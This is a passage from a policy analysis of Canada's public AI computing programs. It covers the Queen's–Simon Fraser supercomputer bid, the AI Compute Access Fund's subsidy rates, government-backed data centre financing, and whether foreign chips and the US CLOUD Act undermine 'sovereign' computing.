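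His economic claims need more caution. Queen's University's *Digital infrastructure driving productivity* (2024) cites a return of $43 for every dollar invested in the United States in supercomputers shared by researchers and industry. For the European Union it cites a return of 60 to 1, an estimate that also accounts for jobs. The article names neither study. Such ratios depend heavily on which projects a study includes and how much of each success it credits to the computer, so they are a poor basis for predicting the return on a first Canadian machine.

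Some of the gains could also leave the country. The Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, supported sovereign computing in 2024 but said most Canadian companies had more trouble commercializing AI than getting computing power. The council said foreign firms owned 75 percent of the patents from Canada's national AI strategy. A testbed might help a startup finish a product, but a foreign company could still buy the startup.

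### The Queen's–Simon Fraser bid

Queen's University and Simon Fraser University have described their bid in the most detail. Their partnership, announced on March 26, 2026, would run a top-10 machine in Kingston and a top-25 machine in British Columbia as one coordinated system, which Queen's University (2026) called a "distributed model." The table draws on that announcement and the universities' separate agreements with Bell and the Université de Sherbrooke.

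| Partner | Planned role | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's | Designs, builds and operates the Kingston supercomputer; chooses and buys the chips; runs the advanced technology program | Researchers who worked on top-10 systems abroad |
| Simon Fraser | Hosts the British Columbia machine and contributes operating experience | Fir, with 640 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and a data centre with a PUE of 1.07 |
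| Bell | Designs, finances, builds and maintains the Kingston building; helps expand capacity in British Columbia | A fibre network and experience with large facilities |
| Sherbrooke | Develops quantum algorithms and security methods; works on energy use and training | A quantum institute and experience with small data centres |

Bell's part matters most for the budget. Under the agreement Queen's University (2025) announced in December, Bell would deliver a finished building with a system to recapture waste heat, and Queen's would be responsible for the computer inside. Grant said in The Queen's Journal's *Queen's bids for future of supercomputing with proposed national facility* that "Bell building us a facility means that we can spend more money on chips."

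That is true at the start, but Bell will presumably want its money back. The partners haven't published the terms. If Bell charged rent, the cost of the building would move from the construction budget to the operating budget, and the rent may count towards ISED's limit on operational spending. Bell could instead earn a return from industrial customers or contribute part of the building, and either would leave more federal money for the computer. An assessor would need to see the lease to know how many extra chips the arrangement pays for.

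In *SFU joins forces with Queen's University to build secure, made-in-Canada supercomputing capability* (2026), Simon Fraser University says it has agreements with several Canadian suppliers, including Hypertec, which makes servers, and Moment Energy, which makes energy storage systems from used electric-vehicle batteries. These agreements could help the bid's score for economic impact, although the university doesn't specify what each company would supply.

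The Kingston machine would be much larger than anything the partners run now. In January, Lowey said Canada's fastest supercomputer, the Telus machine, ran at 22.7 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), compared with about 250 to 300 for a typical top-10 system. To match that, Queen's would need a machine roughly 11 to 13 times as fast as Telus's, and probably faster still by 2028, since other countries keep building. Lowey listed the Telus machine as 78th in the rankings and Fir as 87th, whereas Hemmadi had listed Fir as 78th.

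Queen's has been less consistent about its target than its announcements suggest. A university fundraising page gives the goal as a machine in the top 20. The university's plans have also grown since 2024, when it proposed a preview system of 256 GPUs followed by a full one of 2,048. At the time, Grant put the cost of a world-class machine at $500 million. By March 2026, the two universities were seeking $900 million, according to a Business in Vancouver report cited by Academica. ISED later offered slightly less.

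A research group might start on the smaller machine, running its software on a few dozen GPUs and fixing whatever breaks, then trying several hundred to see whether the job still runs efficiently. Once the job passed that test, the group would move to Kingston for the full run. This would save time on the larger machine, where a mistake can tie up thousands of chips.

Grant calls the smaller machines "readiness systems" and described them to Lowey as identical to the main one except in size. That similarity is essential because if the British Columbia machine had different chips or different links between them, a group that tuned its software there could have to tune it again in Kingston. The universities call the machines complementary and coordinated, but they haven't said that the hardware will match.

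The agreement with Sherbrooke came on June 22, three weeks after applications closed, so the bid submitted by the deadline can't have included the signed agreement, though it may have mentioned the plan. Queen's University (2026) confirmed in its announcement that Queen's and Simon Fraser had jointly applied to SCIP. The partners will work on security against future quantum computers, systems that combine quantum and ordinary processors, distributed data centres, and training. Jonathan Genest, an associate vice-president at Sherbrooke, considers training the priority, according to The Queen's Journal's *Queen's signs MOU with Université de Sherbrooke to advance national supercomputing system*. The agreement also gives the bid a French-speaking partner in Quebec.

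Queen's presents Kingston's location between Toronto, Ottawa and Montreal as another advantage. Grant argues in Queen's University's *Ryan Grant* that governments and companies with sensitive data may have to visit the machine in person. But Grant also told Lowey that most people don't need physical access at all. Power and a finished building should therefore count for more than location.

### The other bidders

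ISED doesn't publish applicants' names. When the call opened in April, Hemmadi named only one other potential bidder, the Alliance, which later confirmed that it was leading a bid. The Alliance had been publicly looking for sites and had received $341 million from ISED in 2025 under a different program. It has published less about its machine than Queen's has, and its 2025 slides focus on the accompanying national data platform, testbed for Canadian technology and training programs.

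In January, Grant expected a proposal from Quebec, "probably Laval University," but this was a competitor's guess. Universities in Alberta and Toronto don't appear to have announced their own bids. Some university efforts from the 2025 round may have since merged or dropped out, and others may have applied without announcing it.

### One site or several

The two known bidders disagree about how far to concentrate the money. In *AI sovereignty depends on scale and consistency*, the Alliance's chief executive, George Ross, and its board chair, Feridun Hamdullahpur, call for one supercomputer at one site under one organization. They argue that funding agencies have spread money over many systems, most of which serve local needs. Because the hardware differs, researchers must learn each system separately and lose time and money when they move their work. Some may turn to foreign clouds instead.

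There are good reasons to want more than one site. With only one site, a fire or power failure would stop everyone's work, and most of the new expertise would gather in one city. Grant wants small copies of the main machine on separate power grids, partly so that teams in the West, the East and French-speaking Quebec can learn to run it. Genest adds that Canada's long distances create problems that an imported design won't solve.

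But Grant also thinks it would be a mistake to split the money three ways and build a smaller machine in each place. An operator can divide a machine with 6,000 GPUs among three groups, but it can't combine three machines of 2,000 GPUs in different provinces nearly as well, because the links between cities are too slow. One large machine can therefore do almost everything the three smaller ones can, as well as jobs too large for any of them.

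How much this matters depends on how often researchers need the whole machine. A job that used all 6,000 GPUs for ten days would take 1.44 million GPU-hours and keep everyone else waiting. Splitting the machine would be a serious loss if Canadian researchers ran such jobs every month. If they ran only one a year, they could do most of their work just as well on three smaller machines, and could perhaps run the largest job on a machine in Europe.

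Ross and Hamdullahpur also want the operator to be a national organization, free from the demands of any one university or region. That description fits their own employer, but their concern is reasonable, because a university that hosts the machine might favour its own researchers. A separate service provider will allocate the time, but the host could still move its own jobs forward in the queue unless the rules prevented it.

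The regions would still have computing power if Canada built a single new machine. The country already has five major public systems, at universities in British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec, and the Alliance's slides describe SCIP's money as an addition to them. Grant also wants investment in those systems to continue. The existing systems can run many of the smaller jobs and keep some expertise spread around the country, which weakens the case for dividing the new money by region.

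They can't serve as exact rehearsals for the new machine because their hardware differs. A small copy would be useful for that, and it could keep some urgent work going if the main site failed. But the second machine in the Queen's–Simon Fraser plan would be a top-25 supercomputer, far larger than a small copy. If it took a fifth of the hardware money, Kingston would have about a fifth fewer chips. Unless British Columbia, Bell or another partner pays for much of the second machine, a smaller one would fit Grant's own argument better.

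## The case for supporting companies and private data centres

Neither of the two known bids would much help a company that needs chips next month, or one that needs them around the clock to serve customers. Start-up founders, data-centre builders and some former federal advisers want the government to help such companies rent computing power, or to help private firms build it.

People who favour supporting companies and private data centres seldom argue against the supercomputer. Sean Mullin, a former lead economic adviser to the prime minister, helped design the 2024 strategy that funds both approaches. The disagreement is about which should come first, and funding has shifted towards companies. In December 2024 the supercomputer had $705 million and the AI Compute Access Fund had $300 million. By November 2026 the fund had $1 billion, more than the $890 million on offer to the supercomputer's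 builder.

### Scale, speed and products

The strongest argument for supporting companies and private data centres is the scale of demand. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the federal government in June 2026, cites an estimate that commercial users will need 5,500 megawatts of AI computing in Canada by 2030. Boston Consulting Group put the capacity available now at 300 megawatts, so capacity would have to grow about eighteenfold in roughly four years.

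According to the investment firm Brookfield, quoted in Torys (2026), a very large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to construct, plus more than $30 million per megawatt for computing equipment. At $40 million per megawatt, 5,500 megawatts would cost $220 billion. SCIP's budget is less than half a percent of that. Brookfield normally reports in US dollars, so the gap may be even wider.

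Bell's plan for Saskatchewan is a rough check on the figure. The company has announced a $50 billion buildout there, according to BetaKit, and wants the site to reach 1,200 megawatts. If the whole sum is for that site, it comes to about $42 million a megawatt. Ottawa can't pay for construction on this scale, so supporters of the private route would use public money to draw in private capital.

The estimate of 5.5 gigawatts deserves some caution because the government acknowledged that estimates vary and didn't name the analysis behind this one. The government also expects hyperscalers, the giant, mostly American cloud companies, to provide much of the capacity and serve both foreign and Canadian customers. Some of the capacity built in Canada may therefore do nothing for Canadian start-ups.

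The private route has been quicker so far. Although the Access Fund and SCIP date from the same budget, the fund's first recipients had their awards by May 2026, while SCIP's machine is unlikely to offer even partial service until at least two years later, in mid-2028.

Companies also need computing that is available continuously. Suppose a Canadian firm sells software that looks for tumours in medical scans. Training its model might take two weeks a year, and the firm could wait in a queue for that. Once hospitals start using the software, the firm needs a smaller number of chips day and night, and doctors expect an answer within seconds. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. A research supercomputer usually runs jobs that finish and make way for the next one, which suits training much better than inference. An operator could reserve some chips for continuous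 service, but researchers would then lose the use of them.

Paying companies' computing bills also means the government doesn't have to guess what they will need. SCIP's bidders had to choose a design in the spring of 2026 for a machine that opens in 2028. A company renting from a cloud provider can pick the chip that suits its product now, and one of the fund's stated objectives is to let companies use a range of suppliers in a fast-changing industry. If few companies apply, the government spends little, whereas a supercomputer needs staff and its chips lose value even when it sits idle.

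### How the Access Fund pays

The fund is for companies with fewer than 500 employees that develop AI products or services and have either revenue or at least a Series A investment, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Each can claim support on computing costs of between $100,000 and $5 million. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page sets out the process under the first call:

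1. The company files a short statement of interest, and ISED checks whether it is eligible.
2. If it is, the company submits a full application with a budget and a plan for bringing its product to market.
3. ISED assesses the application and offers a contribution agreement.
4. The company rents the computing power, pays the bill and then claims part of it back.

A small firm needs cash up front, because a start-up with a $1 million cloud bill has to pay the whole bill and wait for its refund. Even then, it may not get to keep the money. Under ISED's June 2025 program guide, the department could require repayment from a company whose project offered weaker public benefits, or waive repayment if the company met certain milestones.

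On November 26, 2026, Solomon announced more generous terms for companies that rent from a Canadian-owned "sovereign provider." BetaKit reported that ISED will now cover up to 80 percent of their eligible costs, and up to 50 percent for other services. Faisal (2026) adds in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* that the 80 percent rate applies only to providers owned, operated and governed in Canada, and the 50 percent rate to "other eligible Canadian-based providers." That would rule out support for computing done abroad, consistent with the earlier guide, under which ISED planned to stop covering foreign services on April 1, 2027.

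The table shows how $1 million of eligible costs would divide between ISED and the company at the maximum rates.

| Where the company rents | June 2025 rules: ISED pays | June 2025 rules: company pays | November 2026 rules: ISED pays | November 2026 rules: company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned provider, data centre in Canada | $667,000 | $333,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Foreign-owned provider, data centre in Canada | $667,000 | $333,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
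| Data centre outside Canada | $500,000, until March 2027 | $500,000 | Probably nothing | Probably $1 million |

The second row shows a bigger change than the rise from 67 to 80 percent that news coverage focused on. Under the old guide, a multinational counted as Canadian if it had a registered entity in the country and kept the computers and data there. An American cloud company with a data centre in Montreal therefore qualified for the same rate as a Canadian-owned rival. If such companies now fall into the 50 percent group, their customers will pay 50 percent of the bill instead of 33 percent, while customers of Canadian-owned providers will pay 20 percent.

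This lets Canadian-owned providers charge much more than foreign-owned ones and still compete. A start-up that pays 20 percent of a Canadian-owned provider's bill and 50 percent of a foreign-owned provider's spends less with the Canadian-owned provider until its price reaches two and a half times the competitor's. If the foreign-owned cloud charges $1 million for a job and the Canadian-owned one charges $2.4 million, the start-up pays $500,000 at the first and $480,000 at the second, so it chooses the second. The government then pays $1.92 million instead of $500,000 for the same computing. ISED would have to compare prices before approving a project to keep some of the subsidy from rewarding high prices.

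The government accepts some extra cost because it wants the fund to build an industry as well as help start-ups. Solomon said the new terms help "create the demand that supports investment" in Canadian infrastructure. A provider with fifty subsidized customers can show lenders a steady income, add chips and perhaps lower its prices as it grows. The plan is reasonable if supply can expand quickly, but founders report that it currently can't. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit in November.

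If Asaria is right, subsidizing rentals will do little in the short run to increase the computing power available to companies. Suppose companies want 2,000 GPUs but there are only 1,000 to rent. A subsidy lets them bid more for the same 1,000, and much of the extra money goes to the providers. Asaria's complaint is therefore a better argument for building more computing capacity than for the Access Fund, although the fund can still help a small Canadian firm outbid a larger one for scarce chips.

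ISED has also been slow to award the money. In the 2025 guide, it promised to try to make decisions within 60 to 90 business days after a call closed. The first call closed on July 31, 2025, so the 90 days ended in early December. The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 projects, worth $66 million, on May 12. Another 45 companies, with just over $52 million, were not announced until November, almost sixteen months after the call closed. ISED may have told some of them privately before then, but a young company can run out of money during a wait that long.

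The fund has committed about $118 million to 89 companies, an average of $1.3 million each. Roughly $880 million remains, and Faisal reports that the program now runs until March 31, 2030. ISED committed about $7 million a month between June 2025, when applications opened, and November 2026. It would have to triple that rate, to about $22 million a month, to commit the rest by the end date. The higher reimbursement rate will help by allowing larger awards.

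ISED is starting the new phase with health and life sciences companies. They have until January 4, 2027, to apply, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. Other applicants have to wait for a later call.

### The Compute Challenge and Cohere

The AI Compute Challenge uses public money to increase the supply of computing power. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) describes the Challenge's purpose as growing "Canadian AI champions" through new or larger data centres. Companies, consortia and company-university partnerships could propose projects. The government would help fund the ones it chose, and the data centres would sell computing power commercially. When it opened the Access Fund, the Government of Canada (2025) said the Challenge would prioritize projects with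 a high return on public investment and good environmental performance.

A contribution like this can make a marginal project worth building. If a data centre costs $1 billion and investors will put in only $800 million at the returns they expect, $200 million of public money covers the rest, and the country gets five dollars of construction for each public dollar. If the investors would have built it anyway, the country gets the same data centre and the owners are $200 million better off. The two cases look the same from outside, so only the company knows whether it needed the money.

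The best-known award has raised this difficulty. In December 2024, a day after the Challenge opened, Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, announced up to $240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments. That was about a third of the Challenge's $700 million. The money would help Cohere commit to buying computing power from a new Canadian data centre built by another company, and that commitment would help the builder raise private capital.

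The builder turned out to be CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Critics objected that a program with "sovereign" in its name would pay a foreign firm for computing, with much of the money passing through Cohere to CoreWeave. The objection has force because, although the chips would be in Canada and serve a Canadian company, CoreWeave would hold most of the expertise in running them and keep most of the profits. A start-up renting from such a provider would get the lower rate under the Access Fund's new rules.

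The award is defensible. Cohere needed more computing power than Canadian-owned providers could easily supply at the time, and would probably have rented it in the United States otherwise. The new data centre at least put the construction work and the machines in Canada. Cohere is also one of very few companies outside the United States and China that train their own large models, and the national strategy makes keeping the company in Canada a goal in itself.

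It is harder to judge whether Cohere needed the money. Stan (2026) reported in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* that the federal government backed the company's $7 billion funding round in October 2026. The $240 million committed in 2024 equals about 3 percent of that sum. A company that can raise billions could have found $240 million elsewhere, though Cohere was smaller in 2024 and nobody could be sure it would do so well. The money would have paid for about 180 average-sized Access Fund awards.

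### Borrowing on the government's credit

The government plans to use "backstops and offtake agreements" to deliver the 500 megawatts it promised AI companies in Budget 2026. Private firms would own and finance the data centres, supported by the government's creditworthiness, although Stan described the 500 megawatts as Ottawa's "own" computing.

Mullin told BetaKit that the pledge addresses a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem." Lenders trust a large foreign technology company to honour a long lease, but not a start-up with eighteen months of cash, so the data centre builder rents to the foreign company. Without chips, the start-up can't build the product that would earn it a better credit rating.

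An offtake agreement solves this circular problem by making the government the large customer. The government signs a contract to buy, say, $100 million of computing time a year from a data centre that hasn't been built yet. The builder takes the contract to a bank, which lends against it because the federal government will almost certainly pay. When the data centre opens, the government resells the computing time to start-ups.

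With a backstop, the start-ups sign the contracts themselves and the government promises to cover some or all of what they fail to pay. The bank then assesses the same $100 million a year with a federal guarantee behind it. The government pays nothing if the start-ups do well. BetaKit expects Ottawa to pool small companies and guarantee their purchases together, which would spread the risk, since one failure in a pool of twenty would cause only a small shortfall.

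The two tools differ in who signs the contract, but the public can lose the same amount under either in a bad year. The next table assumes that start-ups reserved $100 million of computing but could use and pay for only $60 million, and that the builder couldn't rent the idle chips to anyone else.

| Arrangement | Start-ups pay | Government loses | Builder and its lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
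| No public support | $60 million | Nothing | $40 million |
| Backstop for half the shortfall | $60 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Backstop for the whole shortfall | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| Offtake agreement | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing |

If a start-up failed in a market as tight as the one Asaria describes, the builder would find another tenant within days and nobody would lose much. But start-ups are most likely to fail when demand for AI falls across the industry. Rental prices would fall too, and the builder would struggle to fill the empty space. Pooling the start-ups wouldn't help much, because many would be in trouble at once. Taxpayers would then owe 2026 prices for computing that had become cheap. Mullin noted that builders' current plans assume a huge increase in demand, so the guarantees would put public money behind the same bet.

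A partial backstop would limit that risk. A builder that bears half of any shortfall has a reason to check whether a start-up can pay and to look for another customer when it can't, whereas a fully covered builder has little reason to do either. The government hasn't published terms for the pledge, so it is unclear what share of a shortfall it would cover, for how long, or whether a builder would have to offer idle chips to others before claiming.

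At Brookfield's figure of $40 million a megawatt, 500 megawatts would cost $20 billion to build and equip. Guaranteeing only a tenth of that would expose the government to $2 billion, more than twice SCIP's budget. The government would probably never have to pay most of that money, which makes guarantees attractive to a finance minister and is also why they can receive less scrutiny than a grant of the same size.

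Mullin thought 500 megawatts was a reasonable target. It would be a lot today but perhaps a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029, and the government could spread it over several projects. The target is about 9 percent of the 5.5 gigawatts in the national strategy. Jaxson Khan of Aperture AI was also positive, arguing that other countries are "scrambling to build and attract as much compute as possible" and that Canada could gain an advantage if it set the terms well.

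Ottawa has used similar tools for carbon capture and mining, but has little record of using them for data centres. In December 2024 the Trudeau government committed $15 billion in loans and equity, alongside Canadian pension funds, which it hoped would lead to $45 billion of projects. The Logic reported that the program never launched, and the Carney government's first budget didn't revive it. Officials said in 2025 that they would work out incentives with each developer, and mentioned revenue guarantees and offtake agreements for the government's own use. An offtake agreement of that kind would be safer than the 2026 version, because departments could run their own work on any chips that start-ups didn't want.

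The government then asked Canadian firms and consortia to propose data centres of more than 100 megawatts. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* says the government wanted sites that would serve many kinds of Canadian clients, and preferred projects with a clear path to completion. By June 2026 it was finalizing partnerships that proposed 850 megawatts by 2030 and could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The 500 megawatts in the budget may come partly from the same projects, so adding them to the 850 could count some capacity twice.

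These dates weaken the claim that private builders move faster. The 850 megawatts are due in 2030, about two years after SCIP's first chips should be running. A company can build a data centre quickly once it has money, power and customers, but a project that depends on a federal guarantee also has to wait for officials to design the guarantee, choose the projects and negotiate. Bell's site isn't a fair counterexample yet, since it is still a plan.

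### What the public machine can do that the subsidies can't

Supporters of the supercomputer can reply that most of the people they want to serve aren't eligible for any of this support. The Access Fund is for companies, the 500 megawatts are for AI companies, and the Compute Challenge pays for commercial data centres that charge commercial prices. A climate scientist at Dalhousie with no revenue would gain nothing even if all three fully succeeded. In April, the Government of Canada listed researchers first among the supercomputer's intended users.

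Renting computing also leaves the government with no lasting asset. A $1 billion Access Fund could pay for a great deal of useful work, but in March 2030 the government would own no machine and have no say in how the providers used theirs. The public machine's advantage is slightly smaller than this suggests, because its chips will also be ageing by the early 2030s, though the building, power connection and trained staff should last longer.

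Private construction weakens part of Grant's argument about skills, because engineers at Bell or Telus would also learn to run very large systems. But a company would have less reason to share what they learned, or to let a small Canadian supplier test an unproven part on a machine that paying customers were using.

For the most part, the approaches serve different needs, and the government presents them that way. ISED says the parts of its compute strategy "will work together," and the national strategy lists the public supercomputer and the private data centres side by side. A start-up might develop its first model with a university laboratory on the public machine, use the results to raise money, and then use the Access Fund to serve customers from a commercial cloud.

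However, SCIP's builder will compete for supplies with the private data centres that Ottawa is guaranteeing. If it orders GPUs in 2027, it will be buying from the same few manufacturers and looking for the same engineers. The private builders will order much more and may get better terms. A federal guarantee that helps a company secure its chips early could delay chips for the federal supercomputer.

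The two programs also serve some of the same small companies, since SCIP's operator must give industry a portion of its machine. Suppose a Canadian-owned cloud charges $4 for an hour on one GPU. With the Access Fund paying 80 percent, a start-up would pay 80 cents. If the public machine charged $1.50 to recover its running costs, it would be far cheaper for the country but nearly twice as expensive for the start-up, so the start-up would choose the cloud. The government would then pay $3.20 for an hour that its own machine could have supplied without a further subsidy.

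ISED could let companies claim the supercomputer's fees from the Access Fund. Under the 2025 guide, a provider qualified as Canadian if it was incorporated in Canada and kept all its computers and data there, so a university might qualify. But the government would then subsidize the same computing time twice, by funding the machine and by helping companies pay to use it. It would be simpler to reserve the supercomputer's industry portion for large training runs, which need hundreds of closely connected chips that start-ups struggle to rent, and leave everyday inference to commercial clouds.

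## Whether a Canadian-run machine on foreign chips is under Canadian control

The universities that want a public machine and the companies that want help with private ones both promise "sovereign" computing. A third group doubts that either can deliver it, because both will use American chips. Nvidia has 80 to 90 percent of the market for advanced AI chips, according to RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026), and Canadian firms and governments play no meaningful part in the global AI supply chain. Whoever wins the SCIP money will almost certainly spend much of it on chips that an American company designed and a foreign factory made.

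### What the critics argue

MacMillan argues in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* that Canadian data centres will depend on chips from the United States, semiconductors from Taiwan and batteries from China, so a shortage or a new export restriction would hurt them wherever they were located. He gives the example of Bell, which announced a "sovereign" AI network in May 2025 with the American chip firm Groq as its exclusive provider of inference. Groq was then a real alternative to Nvidia, but seven months later Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder.

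The security technologist Bruce Schneier asks whether the federal compute strategy is "just a passthrough to investment in American Big Tech" (Schneier, 2026, *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*). The political scientist Guillaume Beaumier argues in Policy Options that Canada risks "funding its own dependence" by relying on data centres that foreign companies largely control (Beaumier, 2026, *Canada needs to develop its own AI computing power*). Beaumier also reports that the United States has nearly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power.

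Both criticize the whole $2 billion strategy, and their titles call for something close to SCIP. Their objection applies better to the $240 million that Ottawa committed to Cohere for computing in a CoreWeave data centre. *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an internal ISED document suggesting that CoreWeave got the work because Nvidia gives it "first access" to new chips. If so, Ottawa accepted an American operator to get American chips sooner.

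The best reply to the critics is that nobody can meet their standard. In *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada* (Lowey, 2026), Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto's Munk School said that full AI sovereignty is out of Canada's reach. One Dutch company, ASML, designs almost all the machines that make the most advanced chips. Khan doubted that Canada could assemble the minerals, designs and factories within five to ten years, according to Research Money. He and Mullin would focus on protecting the most sensitive data and avoiding economic coercion.

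Solomon, the minister, says "sovereignty is not solitude," a phrase Koetsier used in the title of *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*, and wants to build alternatives with partners such as Germany. An article on exit plans in Policy Options (2026) argues that governments should be free to buy the best tool available, provided they can stop using it later. It treats the cost of preparing to leave as an insurance premium.

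These replies accept the critics' facts about the supply chain. They also suggest judging control by how much Canada would lose, and how quickly, if a foreign court, government or company acted against it, which is a more useful test than whether every part is Canadian.

### Location, operation, law and supply

The word "sovereign" covers at least four things: where the machine is, who owns and runs it, whose laws apply to its data, and who can cut off its supply of parts. A machine can be sovereign in one sense but not another. For example, a data centre in Montreal owned and run by an American cloud company is in Canada, but the company is subject to American law.

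In an exchange recorded by the Senate of Canada, the government defined "sovereign compute" as Canadian-controlled data centres and "sovereign cloud" as sensitive information kept under Canadian law. A supercomputer that holds hospital records would need to meet both definitions. The Alliance's leaders, Ross and Hamdullahpur, ask for public computing on Canadian soil and less dependence on foreign-owned clouds.

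SCIP's program guide, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, has clauses on all four, but they vary in strength.

| Question | What bidders must show | How firm the requirement is |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the machine and its data stay? | A machine in Canada, and data management that gives priority to keeping data there | Firm for the machine, flexible for the data |
| Who owns and runs it? | Canadian ownership or contractual control of core computing and storage; Canadian decisions on components, users and purposes | Firm, since a bid without Canadian control fails the first screening |
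| Whose law reaches the data? | A plan to identify and manage cross-border legal problems | A credible plan is enough |
| Who can cut off parts or software? | Safeguards against foreign restriction, a risk assessment, and supply contracts that limit lock-in | Unclear for the safeguards; the contract terms apply "when possible" |

The guide is inconsistent about whether data must stay in Canada. ISED defines a sovereign system as one that "ensures data residency," but a few lines later it asks only that operators manage data while "prioritizing" residency. Hemmadi took this to mean that ISED doesn't absolutely require data to stay in Canada. Some flexibility makes sense, because a physicist working with colleagues in Geneva has to send results abroad, and doing so does no harm. But the exception should depend on the kind of data, and ISED has left bidders to propose which data it covers.

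ISED words the safeguards against foreign restriction in three ways. In the sovereignty requirements, it asks bidders to "limit instances" in which a foreign party can unilaterally restrict use or access. The application form instructions are stricter and describe safeguards under which the foreign party "cannot" do so. For the pass-or-fail screening, the safeguards must "prevent" foreign interference and "extraterritorial restriction."

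If ISED applied the last version literally, every bid with American chips would fail, because no contract can stop the US government from banning an export. That stricter wording is workable only for a machine already in Canada. A bidder can refuse software that a vendor could disable remotely and keep the passwords in Canadian hands, but it can't promise that anyone will sell it replacements in 2031. ISED should settle on one version in the contribution agreement and apply it separately to the running machine and to future supplies.

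The rules on who runs the machine are better. Canadians must decide which components go in, who gets access and for what purposes, and they need enough expertise to make those decisions themselves. They also need "deep technology audit rights," including access to vendors' proprietary code under a non-disclosure agreement, so that Canadian experts can review changes to firmware (the basic software built into hardware) before installing them. A university that owned every chip but had to accept whatever the vendor installed would have much less control than its ownership suggests.

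In *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that enforceable control matters more for security than domestic ownership or server location. Its funders would benefit from that conclusion, but ITIF is right that ownership alone doesn't determine who can read the data or stop the machine.

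### A US court orders a supplier to hand over data

The U.S. Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The act's main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control," whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

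American investigators usually request evidence from the Canadian government under a treaty, and a Canadian court issues an order where the law requires one. An order under the CLOUD Act instead goes directly to the company, so no Canadian judge sees it.

Suppose American investigators want a research team's files from the supercomputer and serve an order on one of its suppliers. Whether they succeed depends on several things:

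1. The supplier has to provide a service the law covers, such as communications, or computer storage or processing offered to the public. A company that only sold the chips doesn't qualify by making the sale.
2. American courts must have jurisdiction over the supplier. They clearly do if it has its headquarters in the United States, and they may if it is a Canadian company with enough business there.
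3. The supplier must be able to get the data. Courts look at both its legal rights and its everyday technical access, according to Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*.
4. If all of this holds, the supplier must comply or persuade an American court to change the order.

Canadian ownership doesn't necessarily protect a company at the second step. The trade lawyer Barry Appleton (2026, *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*) argues that Bell's parent company, BCE, is "almost certainly" within reach because it bought Ziply Fiber, an American internet provider, in August 2025. Telus has more than 1,600 employees at a subsidiary in Nevada. Courts might also find jurisdiction over a university, but its ties to the United States would usually be weaker.

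The third step matters most for the Queen's–Simon Fraser bid, in which Bell would supply the Kingston building. If Bell only supplied the building and couldn't log in, it would have no research files to hand over. If it also ran the storage system or held an administrator's password, an American order could reach the files through Bell. An order could also reach them through an American contractor with remote access for maintenance, or through a cloud company that kept backups. ISED lets bidders include "cloud rental" in their budgets, so backups on a foreign-owned cloud are a real possibility.

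The law generally requires American investigators to get a judge's warrant for the contents of stored files, although a subpoena is enough for some account records. Both are used in criminal investigations, so most users of a research machine are unlikely targets. A provider can also object that complying would break another country's law.

That objection is weak for Canada. The Act gives providers a formal way to raise it only when the other country has a data-sharing agreement with Washington, and in March 2026 Canada was still negotiating one. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on judges' willingness to respect foreign law. Appleton points to the Bank of Nova Scotia cases of the 1980s, in which American courts demanded records from the Canadian bank's branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank argued that handing them over would break Bahamian secrecy law, but the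 courts fined it US$1.825 million.

Companies' promises don't remove the risk either. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. The US government is also defending the CLOUD Act. *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a November 23 memo instructing American diplomats to counter other governments' objections.

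Canada could respond with an order under the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, which lets the attorney general forbid people in Canada from giving documents to a foreign tribunal. The order might strengthen a supplier's case in an American court. But it wouldn't bind the supplier's American parent, and it isn't clear that an investigator, as opposed to a court, counts as a "foreign tribunal." Canada has never prosecuted anyone under its existing order on Cuba, despite apparent violations.

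Keeping suppliers away from the data would be more reliable. Khan recommends encryption, which he told Research Money would leave a foreign government with "a scrambled mess" (*Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*). He is right about stored files, provided that only Canadians hold the keys. Data is harder to protect while a job is running, because the chips normally work on an unencrypted copy, which an engineer with full access to the system could read. For sensitive work, the operator would also need to ban remote maintenance by foreign firms or have its own staff supervise every session.

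The guide allows all of these measures but doesn't exclude a supplier just because it is subject to foreign law. Appleton's definition of a sovereign cloud would exclude such suppliers and also require Canadian-held encryption keys. A strict exclusion could rule out Bell and Telus along with the American firms, leaving universities with few large partners. A more practical rule would require that no company subject to American orders can read sensitive data.

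ISED's new definition of a sovereign provider under the AI Compute Access Fund has a similar gap. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute called it "the clearest definition we've seen" (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). Law professor Michael Geist argues that it still falls short on data sovereignty (Geist, 2026, *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*). A provider could be Canadian-owned, keep all its data in the country and still have an American subsidiary. ISED says the definition applies strictly to the fund, so it doesn't apply to SCIP.

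### Washington restricts chips or spare parts

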